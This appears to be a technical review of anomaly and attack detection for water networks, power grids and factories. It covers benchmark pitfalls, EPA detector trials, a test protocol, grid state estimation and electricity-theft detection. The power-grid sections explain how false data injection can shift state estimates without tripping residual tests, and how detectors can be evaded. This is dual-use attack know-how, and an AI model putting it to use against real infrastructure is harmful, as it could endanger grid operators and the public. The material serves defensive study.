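**WADI** comes from a small working model of a city's water distribution network. Kim and colleagues describe 123 sensors and actuators recorded over 16 days, with attacks in the last two days. Their training data has 784,537 rows, or about nine days at one row a second, so it was probably a shortened version of the 14 days without attacks. Sarfraz and colleagues tested detectors on all 127 columns and again on the 112 that some recent papers use. Two papers that report scores on WADI may therefore have used different data.

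**BATADAL** is a set of simulated hourly readings, created for a contest between attack detectors. It lacks the sensor faults and maintenance work of a real network. The first 30% of its test period contains no attacks, so a researcher who sets that part aside for tuning can't measure recall on it.

**HAI** comes from a South Korean testbed that links real boiler, turbine and water equipment through a simulated power plant. Its releases differ in their sensors and attacks, so scores can be compared only within one release.

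In SWaT and WADI, normal operation also changes between the training and test periods, as with SWaT's conductivity sensor. Some researchers have compared the two periods and removed the sensors that changed, 11 from SWaT and ten from WADI, before training a detector. This reduces false alarms in the test, but it relies on knowing how the sensors will behave later. An engineer at a working plant could remove only the sensors that had already been unstable.

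### What newer benchmarks have changed

*SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 papers published up to 2021 that proposed industrial intrusion detectors. On average, each paper used 1.3 datasets for testing. A detector that does well at one plant may have settings that suit only that plant.

More recent benchmarks test more methods on more realistic data. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 detectors on a standard simulated chemical plant and on recordings from a small working distillation plant in Germany. The average F1 was 0.859 on the simulation and 0.532 on the real plant, and no detector exceeded 0.718 on any of the three real datasets.

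Hartung and colleagues attribute the drop to three differences. Sensor noise was 5 to 20 times higher in the real plant. Faults also developed gradually, whereas the simulation introduces them as sudden steps. And the plant's controllers compensated for faults, so a clogged pipe might first appear as a pump working harder while the flow stayed normal. This compensation is a good reason to give a detector the pump and valve commands as well as the sensor readings.

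Neural networks beat simpler methods in this benchmark, unlike in the tests by Sarfraz and colleagues on SWaT and WADI. Averaged over the three real datasets, the best neural network scored 0.624 and the best simple method 0.562. But the benchmark included 26 neural networks and only four simple methods, so luck could have raised the neural networks' best score more, since the best of each kind was chosen after the test. The result is a reason to try both kinds on a plant's own data.

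Scoring has improved less consistently. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) classifies metrics partly by whether random or sparse alarms can inflate them. *Scale-Robust and Global-Aware Representation Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) still reports point-adjusted scores. Its best F1 on SWaT is 0.945, compared with 0.846 for nearest neighbour. Even the higher score is slightly below the 0.96 that random alarms would get in the example with ten-minute attacks.

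*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) deals with a similar weakness in a newer measure called VUS. VUS gives partial credit for alarms close to an attack, within a margin called a buffer. A wider buffer also raises the score of a random detector. The paper therefore builds on a standard correction for chance:

adjusted score = (score − average random score) / (highest possible score − average random score).

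If a detector scores 0.60 and random alarms average 0.40 on a scale that ends at 1, the adjusted score is (0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.33. A buyer can apply the same adjustment to other measures if the supplier reports how random alarms score on them.

The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. Researchers at RWTH Aachen University compared ways of sorting continuous readings into categories for a detector, according to Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*. One method had the best accuracy, another the best recall, and a third did best on measures that combine detection with timing. In the same study, a detector based on a large language model raised almost constant alarms on most parts of SWaT, so it could have looked excellent if judged by recall alone.

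### Evidence from water utilities

The EPA Challenge tested detectors of drinking-water contamination on records from working utilities. The detectors used measurements such as chlorine, acidity and conductivity. Like cyber-attack detectors, they had to find rare events in noisy readings.

EPA obtained a year of data from six monitoring stations at four US utilities. Developers received the first three months to train their software, then submitted it with fixed settings. EPA ran the software on the remaining 1,568 station-days. To create test events, EPA estimated from laboratory measurements how contamination would change the readings, then added those changes to the recorded data. Each station had 96 simulated events, which varied in contaminant, concentration, speed of onset and starting time. EPA also found 13 real periods of abnormal water quality in the records.

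The table gives results with the developers' own settings. The false alarm rates are per station, calculated from EPA's totals.

| System | Stations tested | Events detected | False alarms a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANARY | 6 | 70% | 6.5 |
| OptiEDS | 6 | 70% | 8.3 |
| BlueBox | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| Event Monitor | 3 | 77% | 16.9 |
| ana::tool | 4 | 45% | 0.8 |

The table isn't a ranking, because the systems ran at different stations and their developers had different aims. EPA thought ana::tool's developers had tried to minimise alarms, while Event Monitor's had tried to catch as many events as possible.

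Station F, where water quality varied a lot and several sensors had problems, produced 3,746 of the 5,687 false alarms. Without it, CANARY's false alarm rate falls from 6.5 a week to 1.7, while its detection of simulated events falls only from 70% to 67%. A utility can learn more from results for each station than from an average. It may also do better to move or repair a troublesome sensor than to change its detection software.

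At the other five stations, normal variation caused 46% of the false alarms and sensor problems caused 38%. Some of the sensor alarms would have been useful to maintenance staff, but EPA still counted them as false because the water was normal.

EPA also recalculated the results at different thresholds. At station D, one setting of ana::tool detected 42% of events with 0.97 false alarms a week. A lower threshold detected 53% with 1.1 a week, or one extra false alarm every 54 days. The next lower threshold raised detection only to 58%, with 1.65 false alarms a week. EPA recommends choosing a threshold near the point where further false alarms bring few extra detections, which here is the middle setting.

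For CANARY, by contrast, raising the threshold at station G from the lowest plotted value to the highest cut false alarms over the whole test from 200 to 84, while detected events fell only from 85 to 83. This happened because CANARY's score usually jumped straight from near zero to one. The same change in threshold can have very different effects on different detectors and stations, so an engineer needs to plot false alarms against detected events across thresholds for each detector at each station.

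EPA concluded that at every station except F, it was possible to detect more than half the events with less than one false alarm a week. That conclusion depends on thresholds chosen after the test. With the settings the developers had submitted, only stations B and E met this standard. The difference shows how much choosing a threshold on test data can overstate a detector's performance.

Across all the systems, the detection rate was 63% for simulated events and 31% for real ones. EPA cautions that 13 real events are too few for a firm conclusion, and the real events were also shorter on average than the simulated ones. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that a detector will do as well in service as it does on simulated events.

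Detection also depended on when the simulated events started. At one starting time at station D, ana::tool detected every event and CANARY detected none. At another, with the same settings, CANARY detected 96% and ana::tool 13%. Events that developed quickly took 5.5 readings to detect on average, and slower ones took 22.3. Stations recorded data every 2 to 20 minutes, so 5.5 readings could take from 11 minutes to almost two hours.

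EPA regards the results as close to a worst case. It deliberately chose difficult stations, and developers could not adjust their software after seeing how it performed. But three teams withdrew after poor results at their first station, which makes the remaining group look better. EPA also helped develop CANARY, so it was testing its own software along with four others.

Most developers changed their systems after the Challenge, so its figures don't describe current products. EPA's later *Water Security Initiative* (2014) evaluates water quality monitoring in a Cincinnati pilot. *CANARY Eases Water Quality Event Detection* (Hall, Panguluri and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial at a midsize utility and concludes that the software improved the utility's ability to detect events. In 2019, the German university TH Köln ran a contest with data from water quality sensors that had not been continuously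 maintained. Such data are a useful test for a small utility, where sensors may go weeks without attention.

These trials are better evidence about false alarms than about detecting cyber-attacks. Normal variation and faulty sensors will cause false alarms in detectors of both contamination and cyber-attacks, but an attacker who falsifies tank levels leaves different signs from a contaminant in a pipe.

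### A test protocol

The following steps avoid the errors above. They assume that staff have already cleaned and frozen the training data.

1. **Split the records by time.** Train on the oldest part, set the threshold on the next and test on the most recent. Leave a gap between the parts at least as long as the detector's window, so that no window contains readings from both. With a year of records, seven months of training, two of threshold-setting and three of testing is a reasonable start. The test won't cover every season, so the plant should repeat it later.

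2. **Fix the rules before opening the test data.** Write down the threshold, how flagged readings merge into alarms, how late an alarm can be and still help, and the false alarm rate that staff can handle. If someone changes a setting after seeing the results, the plant needs fresh test data.

3. **Prepare attacks and faults.** Most plants will have to add false readings to a copy of their normal data. Engineers should repeat each test event at several times of day and in several operating modes, because the EPA results varied so much with starting time. In a copied record, the plant can't respond to the false readings as a real one would. Zhou and colleagues report that operators usually give security vendors access to test facilities that run the same PLC logic as the plant, and these are a safer and more realistic place to stage attacks.

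4. **Score by event.** List every attack, whether the detector found it and how long it took. Suppose a test has one 90-minute attack and nine ten-minute attacks. Detector A flags all of the long attack and nothing else, so it catches half the attack minutes but one attack in ten. Detector B flags the first three minutes of every attack, so it catches 17% of the minutes but all ten attacks. With the same false alarm rate, B is far more useful.

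5. **Report false alarms per week and their causes.** Give the figure for each station or stage of the plant, and include the worst week as well as the average. Count alarms from faulty sensors separately, since maintenance staff may want them.

6. **Compare with simple methods and with chance.** Run fixed limits, a process invariant and PCA on the same data, each with a threshold that gives the same number of false alarms. Then do the same with random alarms. A random detector that flags 0.5% of minutes would hit a 60-minute attack 26% of the time and a nine-hour attack 93% of the time, so finding one long attack proves little.

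7. **Allow for small numbers.** A detector that finds ten out of ten test attacks could still miss up to 26% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. If it finds 36 out of 36, the figure is 8%. These limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

8. **Run the detector silently beside the plant.** Send it live data, but send its alarms to an engineer instead of the control room, so that early false alarms don't teach operators to ignore it. The engineer compares each alarm with work orders and operators' notes, and looks for known faults that the detector missed. A silent run with no false alarms for n weeks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3/n a week, again at 95% confidence and assuming that false alarms occur independently. Four quiet weeks therefore leave room for 0.75 false alarms a week, and twelve for 0.25. A run of a few months will also include some maintenance and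 at least one change in demand. If the engineer retrains the detector or moves the threshold during the run, the count starts again.

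## Power grids: state estimates, meters and substations

Control-room staff can't measure everything they need to know about a power grid, so they use software to work out the rest, a process called state estimation. The software takes meter readings, such as the power flowing along each line, and calculates the voltage at every bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. In an alternating-current grid, a voltage has a size and an angle, which describes how far its wave runs ahead of or behind the waves elsewhere. Differences in angle drive power from one bus to another.

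Staff use the state estimate to decide how much each generator should produce and whether the grid could survive the loss of one. A false estimate can lead to a bad decision even when all the equipment is working properly. Grid software has long included a test for bad readings, so a learned detector is useful only if it catches something this test misses.

### The residual test

In its simplest form, state estimation uses the model

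z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state and e is the meters' errors. H is a matrix that describes how strongly each reading depends on each part of the state. It follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. This linear version, known as the DC model, is an approximation. The more accurate AC model replaces H with non-linear equations.

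A grid has more readings than unknowns, and because of meter errors no state fits all the readings exactly. The software picks the state with the smallest sum of squared differences between the measured and calculated readings, and gives accurate meters more weight:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz.

Each weight in W is one divided by the variance of a meter's errors. The residual is z − Hx̂. If its length exceeds a threshold, at least one reading is probably wrong, and the software looks for the faulty reading and discards it.

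Imagine two lines running side by side between two substations. The state is a single number x, the difference in voltage angle between the substations. The first line carries x units of power and the second carries 2x, so H = (1, 2). If x is 1 and the meters are perfect, the readings are (1, 2). With equally accurate meters, the formula for the estimate becomes

x̂ = (z₁ + 2z₂) / 5.

| Error added to the readings | Readings | Estimate of x | Residual | Length of residual |
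|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 2) | 1.2 | (0.8, −0.4) | 0.89 |
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |

An error of 1 in the first meter alone raises the estimate to 1.2. The second line should carry twice as much power as the first, but the readings no longer fit that ratio, so the residual has a length of 0.89 and would exceed a threshold of 0.5. If both readings double, the estimate doubles too and the residual stays at zero. Staff would then believe that the lines carry twice their real load and might cut a generator's output unnecessarily.

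### False readings that agree with the model

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the residual test has this weakness in any grid that uses the linear model. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any change in the state, the readings change from Hx + e to H(x + c) + e. The meters would report these values if the true state were x + c, so the estimate shifts by c and the residual doesn't change, however large c is.

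The 2011 extended version of the paper assumes that the attacker knows the grid's current layout, which changes with daily maintenance and unexpected outages and is normally available only at control centres. The attacker must also tamper with meters, many of them inside guarded substations, or alter their data on the way to the estimator. On a simulated grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, an attacker usually had to falsify about ten meters to shift one chosen part of the estimated state. The researchers noted that experienced operators might notice something odd, and concluded that the attacks posed no immediate threat to real grids.

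Later research has weakened the first requirement, knowledge of the particular grid's layout. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) simulated grids of 14 to 200 buses and showed that past readings and general knowledge of how AC grids behave can replace it. The attacker would still need an archive of readings and a way to alter new ones.

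Partial knowledge of a grid's layout can make an attacker easier to catch. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, simulated attackers who used the linear model to design false readings for an estimator that used the AC model. The residual test stopped raising alarms only as the attacker's knowledge of the layout approached 50% to 100%. Attackers who knew less made large but inconsistent changes to the readings, which produced large residuals.

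### Protected meters, phasor units and checks over time

In the two-line grid, protecting either meter stops the attack, because the attacker can then change only one reading and the change shows up in the residual. In a larger grid, the protected meters must determine the whole state by themselves, so that any false shift in the state would require changing at least one protected reading. This takes at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns. Hoque and colleagues' 14-bus grid has 27 unknowns and 72 readings, so more than a third of its meters would need protection.

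Phasor measurement units (PMUs) measure voltage angles directly, using synchronised clocks. Suppose PMUs in the two-line grid report the true angle difference of 1 while the attacker changes the line readings to (2, 4). The best estimate is then 1.83 and the residual has length 0.91, so the test raises an alarm. If the attacker also changes the PMU data to 2, the residual returns to zero. PMUs therefore help most when their data travel by a route the attacker doesn't control.

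Software can also compare each estimate with the previous ones. A jump in x from 1 to 2 between two consecutive estimates would be suspicious even if the residual is zero. This check needs no new meters, but an attacker can avoid it by introducing the error slowly.

### What learned detectors add

Some learned detectors, like the residual test, check whether the readings are consistent with each other. They are useful where the operator's model of the grid is inaccurate or out of date, because they learn the relations from past readings. But they have the same weakness as the residual test. PCA trained on the two-line grid would learn that the second reading is always double the first, so it would give the false readings (2, 4) a score of zero. Xiao and Weng make this argument for autoencoders and other detectors that measure reconstruction error. More training data or a larger network wouldn't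 help, because the grid could really produce the false readings.

A detector can catch more false estimates if it learns which states are usual. If x stayed between 0.5 and 1.5 all last year, an estimate of 2 is unusual even though it is physically possible. However, such a detector raises false alarms in rare but legitimate conditions, such as a heatwave, and would miss a false shift from 1 to 1.4.

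Missing meters can weaken a learned detector. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that uses relations between readings around closed loops of lines, and tests it on simulated grids of up to 118 buses. A missing meter removes every loop that includes its line. Losing a short loop can weaken detection a lot, because the detector estimates short loops most accurately, though losing a long one sometimes improves the results.

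A more promising idea is to look for readings that fit too well. Some attackers might use a neural network to generate false readings from past data. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the predictable part of the readings, but it can't reproduce random meter noise. Liu, Wu and Liu found in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) that the residuals of such readings are abnormally small.

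The usual residual test squares each residual, divides it by the variance of that meter's errors and adds up the results to get a total, J. If the meter errors follow a bell curve, J follows a chi-squared distribution whose average is the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. For a grid with 72 readings and 27 unknowns, the average is 45, and about 98% of normal totals lie between 26 and 70. The usual test raises an alarm only when J is too high, so a total of 10 would pass. Liu, Wu and Liu's test also raises one when J is too low.

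In simulations of 14-bus and 118-bus grids, the two-sided test caught up to 99% of the false readings produced by three kinds of generator, while the usual test caught at most 5% at a similar false alarm rate. An operator could add the lower limit to existing software without needing examples of attacks. But the researchers did not test attackers who know about the lower limit and adapt to it. The test also wouldn't detect the original attack of 2009, which adds false values to real readings and so keeps their noise.

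### One detector on three sources of data

Hoque and colleagues organised their study around one detector and used three sources of data, since no single source had everything they needed:

- recordings of network traffic and electrical measurements during normal operation and five kinds of attack, without a map of the grid;
- simulated grids with 14 and 118 buses;
- recorded messages from real and virtual substations, without electrical measurements.

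A random forest was trained on 1,529 labelled half-second windows from the first source. The table shows its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six classes, under four ways of splitting the data.

| How the data were split | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Windows shuffled at random | 0.96 |
| Whole blocks of time kept together | 0.93 |
| Train on the past, test on the next block, eight times | 0.88 |
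| Train on the first 75% of each class, test on the rest | 0.80 |

Four other kinds of model also did worse when Hoque and colleagues tested them on later data. Scores for the five models fell by 0.05 to 0.12. A neural network that reads several consecutive windows fell the most, from 0.99, the best score on shuffled data, to 0.87. On the later data, the four non-linear models differed by only 0.03, so the choice of split mattered more than the choice among those models.

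Even 0.88 may be too high. The dataset contains a separate recording for each kind of attack, so a model can learn to recognise the recording session instead of the attack. The two most important inputs were the number of network packets and their total size, which could easily differ between sessions. The same problem affects the apparent benefit of combining data sources. With shuffled windows, macro-F1 was 0.77 for electrical measurements alone, 0.85 for network traffic alone and 0.96 for both.

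Hoque and colleagues also tested how well the detector withstands deliberate evasion. Small changes to the electrical inputs reduced macro-F1 from 0.96 to 0.67, and changing the network inputs as well reduced it to 0.34. These figures are worst cases, because no real intruder could edit the inputs so freely. On the simulated 14-bus grid, macro-F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33 even though every false reading had to obey the linear grid model. In a variant with some unmetered lines, the detector caught only 26% of the false data. Training on similar attacks raised this to 53% but lowered macro-F1 on ordinary data from 0.89 to 0.84.

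The next experiment used the simulated 14-bus grid and simulated network features to test which data a detector needs for each type of attack. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of about 6%.

| Data given to the detector | Disrupted messages | Values changed without regard to the grid model | Values consistent with the grid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network features | 100% | 6% | 6% |
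| Residuals | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

A recall of 6% or 7% is no better than random alarms would achieve. Combining the two sources covers the first two types of attack but does not improve detection of the third.

### Catching a slow attack

Hoque and colleagues compared two tests that monitor the estimated state instead of the residual, to catch false values that agree with the grid model. The first forecasts the next state from the recent trend and keeps a cumulative sum of the errors. The second uses PCA to find the usual combinations of voltages across the grid and measures how far each new estimate lies from them. The simulated attacker shifted the estimated angle at one bus by a fixed amount at each step. The table shows the share of 50 attacks that each test detected.

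| Shift per step | Forecast, 14 buses | PCA, 14 buses | Forecast, 118 buses | PCA, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The forecast adapts to a slow attack, much as a recurrent network can adapt to a stuck level sensor. PCA doesn't adapt, so its results depend on the size of the shift, whatever its speed. On the 14-bus grid, a shift of about 0.36° was enough to stand out. The ordinary residual test missed a shift of 4°, because J averaged 43.6 both with and without the attack.

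PCA may have done worse on the larger grid partly because the trials were short. Each had 40 steps, so the slowest attack could reach 0.8° at most, and PCA might have caught it in a longer trial. The researchers don't yet know the smallest shift PCA can detect on that grid.

Both tests were set to raise a false alarm in 5% of attack-free runs. If a control centre produced one estimate a minute, a 40-step run would take 40 minutes. There would be 36 runs a day, so a 5% rate would mean nearly two false alarms a day (36 × 0.05 = 1.8).

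An attacker who shifts the estimates for several buses together could keep them close to their usual combinations and evade PCA. The simulated demand was also simpler than real demand, which changes with the weather and the season. A grid operator could still try the PCA test with little extra work, because it needs only the estimates that the control centre already produces. Running it for a year without sending its alarms to operators would show how many false alarms real demand causes.

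### Watching substation messages

Substations change voltage and switch power lines on and off. Their devices exchange measurements and commands with control centres using protocols such as IEC 60870-5-104 (IEC-104). Hoque and colleagues cite the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid as proof that a purely digital intrusion can cause large outages. A detector that monitors substation messages may catch an intruder before equipment switches off. A North American standard now covers such monitoring.

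Every message has a header, which identifies the devices and the message type, and a payload, which contains the reported or commanded value. Hoque and colleagues tested a detector that used only the headers and timing of recorded IEC-104 traffic. They divided the traffic into 7,107 two-minute windows, 637 of which included an attack.

| Attack | Windows | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking reports from a device | 65 | 98% |
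| Replaying old messages | 105 | 87% |
| Intercepting and altering messages | 207 | 35% |
| Impersonating a device | 148 | 32% |
| Changing a reported value | 112 | 11% |

Overall, the detector caught about 45% of the attack windows. Its false positive rate was 2.4%, or about 17 wrongly flagged windows a day. Hoque and colleagues don't claim that a control room could accept this many.

The first two attacks change the number or order of messages, while the other three mostly leave the traffic looking normal and change the values it carries. A model that checked for unusual sequences of commands didn't help much either, since none of the attacks introduced a new type of command. A buyer should ask whether a network detector reads the values inside messages, because one that reads only headers can't find a changed value, however good its model is.

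For the last three attacks, between 91% and 96% of the windows the detector missed had a confidence below 0.7. Software could send low-confidence windows to an analyst or compare them with electrical measurements, but this is practical only if few normal windows also fall below 0.7.

Substation staff also need to distinguish attacks from natural events such as short circuits. A supervised detector can learn the difference from labelled examples of both. *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* (Alihodžić, Tuba and Tuba, 2026) uses a standard dataset from Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The data come from PMUs and from relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a fault.

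Using 112 electrical measurements, a model similar to a random forest reached a macro-F1 of 0.912 at separating attacks from natural events. When a search algorithm selected the most useful measurements, 27 on average, the score rose to 0.921. The gain is tiny, but a substation with a slow connection would have to send only about a quarter of the data. As with other supervised detectors, the result is little evidence of how well the model would detect attacks missing from the training examples. The scores could also be too high if parts of the same event appeared in both the training and test data.

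### Finding electricity theft

Utilities can use smart-meter data to look for customers who bypass or tamper with their meters. A smart meter usually reports consumption every 15 to 30 minutes, according to *EnThM* (2026). Researchers have trained support vector machines and neural networks to detect theft from these readings. *EnThM* instead uses simple statistics and allows for daily and seasonal changes in demand. It reports high accuracy on benchmark data, but inspecting real meters would give stronger evidence.

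An energy balance is a useful first check, and it works like the mass balance for a tank. Suppose a neighbourhood transformer delivers 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in a day, the customers' meters add up to 900 and the wires normally lose 30. The missing 70 kWh suggest theft or a faulty meter. The balance doesn't show which customer's supply or meter is involved, so the utility still has to examine individual records. A sudden fall in one household's consumption may be due to theft, but it may also be due to a holiday, new solar panels or an empty home.

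Most customers don't steal electricity, so even a good detector will flag many honest ones. Suppose 1,000 of a utility's 100,000 customers are stealing, and a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. It flags 800 thieves and 1,980 honest customers, so about seven in ten of the people it flags are innocent. A false alarm in a water plant takes up staff time, but a false alarm about theft can lead to a customer losing money or privacy, or ending up in court.

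The energy company E.ON entered a British pensioner's home to inspect his smart meter after AI software wrongly indicated that someone had removed its cover, according to GB News' *Pensioner accuses energy company of 'burglary' after they broke into his home*. E.ON said it had phoned four times and left letters after two visits. The customer said he never received the calls, and he learned only later that AI had prompted the inspection. We can't tell from a single press report how often false alarms lead to home inspections.

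False accusations can also reach court. In Malaysia, a court dismissed a suit by the power company Tenaga Nasional against a factory worker accused of tampering with his meter, and awarded him 30,000 ringgit. Free Malaysia Today's *Set up unit to review cases before going to court* (2025) reports that a member of parliament then proposed an independent unit to review such cases before the company sues. The case may not have involved machine learning, but a utility that treated a detector's output as proof could also bring such a suit and lose.

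Sacramento's municipal utility searched customers' meter data for high consumption, which it treated as a sign of illegal cannabis growing. It gave police more than 33,000 tips over a decade, according to EFF, a digital-rights group representing three petitioners in a case against the programme. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that the utility's analysts admitted that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain the high use. The threshold was 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 and fell steadily afterwards, which would have flagged more ordinary households. A court ended the programme because it broke a state law on the privacy of electricity data.

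A utility can reduce these harms by using a theft score only to decide which meters to inspect. Before an inspection, staff should check the energy balance and look for an innocent explanation, such as a change of occupant. They should also tell the customer what the software flagged. If the utility records the result of every inspection, including those that find nothing, it can measure the detector's precision on its own customers. To measure recall, it would also have to inspect a random sample of the meters that the detector did not flag.

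## Factories and farms

Factories use anomaly detection mainly to find machines that are wearing out. In condition monitoring, sensors track a machine's vibration, temperature, electric current or pressure, and software raises an alarm when the readings suggest a developing fault. Failure prediction estimates whether or when the machine will break down. Farms have begun to use similar methods in greenhouses and irrigation, usually with cheaper sensors and fewer people to check the alarms.

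### What machine readings reveal

A dry bearing heats up, a jammed conveyor makes its motor draw more current, and a leak can lower hydraulic pressure. Vibration can reveal which part of a bearing is damaged. If the outer ring has a crack, each ball strikes it as it rolls past, at a rate that depends on the bearing's dimensions:

strikes per second = (number of balls / 2) × shaft turns per second × (1 − ball diameter / pitch diameter),

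where the pitch diameter is that of the circle through the balls' centres. Take a bearing with nine 10 mm balls, a pitch diameter of 50 mm and a shaft that turns 25 times a second. A crack in the outer ring produces 90 strikes a second. For the inner ring the minus sign becomes a plus, which gives 135. A growing vibration at 90 cycles a second therefore points to the outer ring.

*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how process plants use such signals. Software calculates them from each recording, and analysts set a threshold for each component. After an alarm, an analyst studies the recordings and writes a work order if the fault has grown enough. These systems find most faults, but analysts consider fewer than 20% of the alarms informative. Analysts interviewed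 at two large companies in northern Sweden and an equipment supplier particularly wanted fewer false alarms from faulty cables and sensors.

Responding to alarms can be worthwhile even when most of them are false. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses representative costs of $25,000 for a missed failure of a computer-controlled machine tool and $500 for a false alarm. If 20 of 100 alarms are real, the 80 false ones cost $40,000, while missing the 20 failures would have cost $500,000. At these prices, the plant breaks even with one real fault in 51 alarms. This calculation leaves out the cost of the planned repairs and assumes that staff keep responding when four out of five alarms are false.

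### From an oil leak to a repair

von Enzberg, Naskos and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation and Transfer of Predictive Analytics for Smart Maintenance*, describe a system for finding oil leaks in a hydraulic press at the car-parts maker Benteler. The press stamps heated sheet metal into shape. Its oil tank has a level sensor, but the level rises and falls as the press moves, so a simple limit on the level isn't enough to reveal a leak.

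Suppose each stroke moves the level by 40 mm and a leak lowers it by 2 mm a day. After five days the level is down 10 mm, well within the normal movement. If the software compares only readings from the same point in the stroke, the 10 mm fall stands out. Benteler's system makes two such comparisons, one at the highest pressure and one when the press is idle.

The readings go from the factory floor to a database, and the software filters out unreliable values from the start and end of production batches. It then runs three checks, for unusual values, a trend and a fixed limit. A slow leak should show up as a trend before the readings reach the limit. Rules determine whether a result is serious enough to send to a maintenance engineer's phone. The engineer makes the final assessment, arranges any repair, and can rate the alert and add a comment. Data scientists use the ratings to adjust the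 checks.

Benteler also uses failure prediction, which needs records of past breakdowns. The software looks for recurring patterns in the readings, and random forests learn which ones tend to come before a major failure. The leak checks can start without these records, so they are more useful on a newly monitored machine.

### When normal operation changes overnight

Normal operation in a factory often changes suddenly, unlike drift, which is gradual. Poland, Ravi and Helian (2026) note in *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* that a new material, a change of lubricant or different operating conditions can shift the readings without any mechanical fault. Even an ordinary restart can look odd, as at Benteler, where the motors of a scrap-metal conveyor draw abnormally high current on every cold start.

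Suppose a press motor draws an average of 40 amps when it makes a thin part, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1 amp. When the factory switches to a thicker part, the current rises to 46 amps. That is six standard deviations above the old average, so the detector flags every reading until the batch ends.

Retraining on equal numbers of readings from both parts stops the false alarms but hides faults. The average becomes 43 amps and the standard deviation about 3.2. If a worn gear later raises the current for the thin part to 46 amps, the reading is less than one standard deviation from the average and looks normal. It is better to give the detector the product number, or to keep a separate baseline for each product. A reading of 46 amps is then normal for the thick part but six standard deviations above the average for the thin one.

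Maintenance has the opposite effect when it makes a machine run more smoothly. Suppose a worn bearing vibrates at 4 mm a second and the alarm is set at 6. A new bearing vibrates at 1.5, so its vibration could quadruple before the alarm sounds. Staff should set a new baseline after a repair, but only once they have checked the work.

### Results from working factories

BMW's system prevents about 500 minutes of stoppage a year at its plant in Regensburg, Germany, according to a company press release, Graser's *Smart maintenance using artificial intelligence*. Cars there move through assembly on carriers, and a faulty carrier can stop the line. The software checks for fluctuations in power consumption, abnormal movements and barcodes that are hard to read. It alerts a control centre, which assigns a technician, and staff can then take the carrier off the line for repair. The release is undated,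 but a matching photograph from BMW Group (2023) is dated November 2023.

The plant produces a car every 57 seconds, so it makes about 526 cars in 500 minutes, or roughly half a day's output at full capacity. The system uses data that the equipment already produces, and BMW says the only running costs are storage and computing power. This doesn't count the technicians' time or the six years developers have spent on the system.

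BMW doesn't report how many alarms were false or how it counted prevented stoppages. When a technician removes a suspect carrier, nobody finds out whether it would have stopped the line. The system covered about 80% of the main assembly lines, so BMW could compare stoppages on those lines with stoppages on the other 20%, or with those in earlier years.

Repetitive work suits learned detectors because it quickly produces many comparable readings. BMW Group's *predictive maintenance* describes the monitoring of welding guns that each make about 15,000 spot welds a day.

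Poland and colleagues tested failure prediction on 72 similar machines at nine factories belonging to one company. Their model takes 30 days of readings from 81 sensor channels and predicts whether a fault will occur in the next 7, 14 or 30 days. A month's warning gives the company time to order parts or move production to another plant. The researchers also gave the model information about planned production, which may help it allow for changes of product.

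They trained the model on 43 machines, tuned it on 14 and tested it on the other 15. For the 30-day forecast, precision was 81.8%, recall 80.2% and accuracy (the share of all forecasts that were right) 82.4%. A model that always predicted "no fault" would have been right 72.7% of the time, because a fault followed in 27.3% of the test cases. Of the 18 other models in the comparison, 17 were less accurate than that.

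The precision may be less impressive than it looks, because the published figures are averages of separately calculated scores and don't give the total number of false alarms. If the published recall and accuracy also held for all the test cases combined, precision would be only about 64%. A buyer should ask for the number of correct, false and missed warnings on each machine. The researchers also trained the model only once and didn't test it at a factory that wasn't in the training data, so a company opening a new plant can't assume it will get the same results.

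### False data in failure prediction

An attacker could falsify readings to make a failing machine look healthy. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning enabled Predictive Analytics* (Mode, Calyam and Hoque, 2019) describes itself as the first study to test this on neural networks that predict failures. It used NASA's simulated records of jet engines wearing out. The networks predicted each engine's remaining useful life in cycles, with one cycle equivalent to an hour of flight.

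The researchers assumed an attacker with access to the aircraft who could alter 3 of the engine's 21 sensor readings and knew each sensor's normal limits. The attacker's aim was to delay maintenance. By the researchers' account, changes of no more than 0.05% had a large effect:

| Network | Typical error before (cycles) | During a continuous attack | During a 20-cycle attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 7.5 | 139 | 47 |
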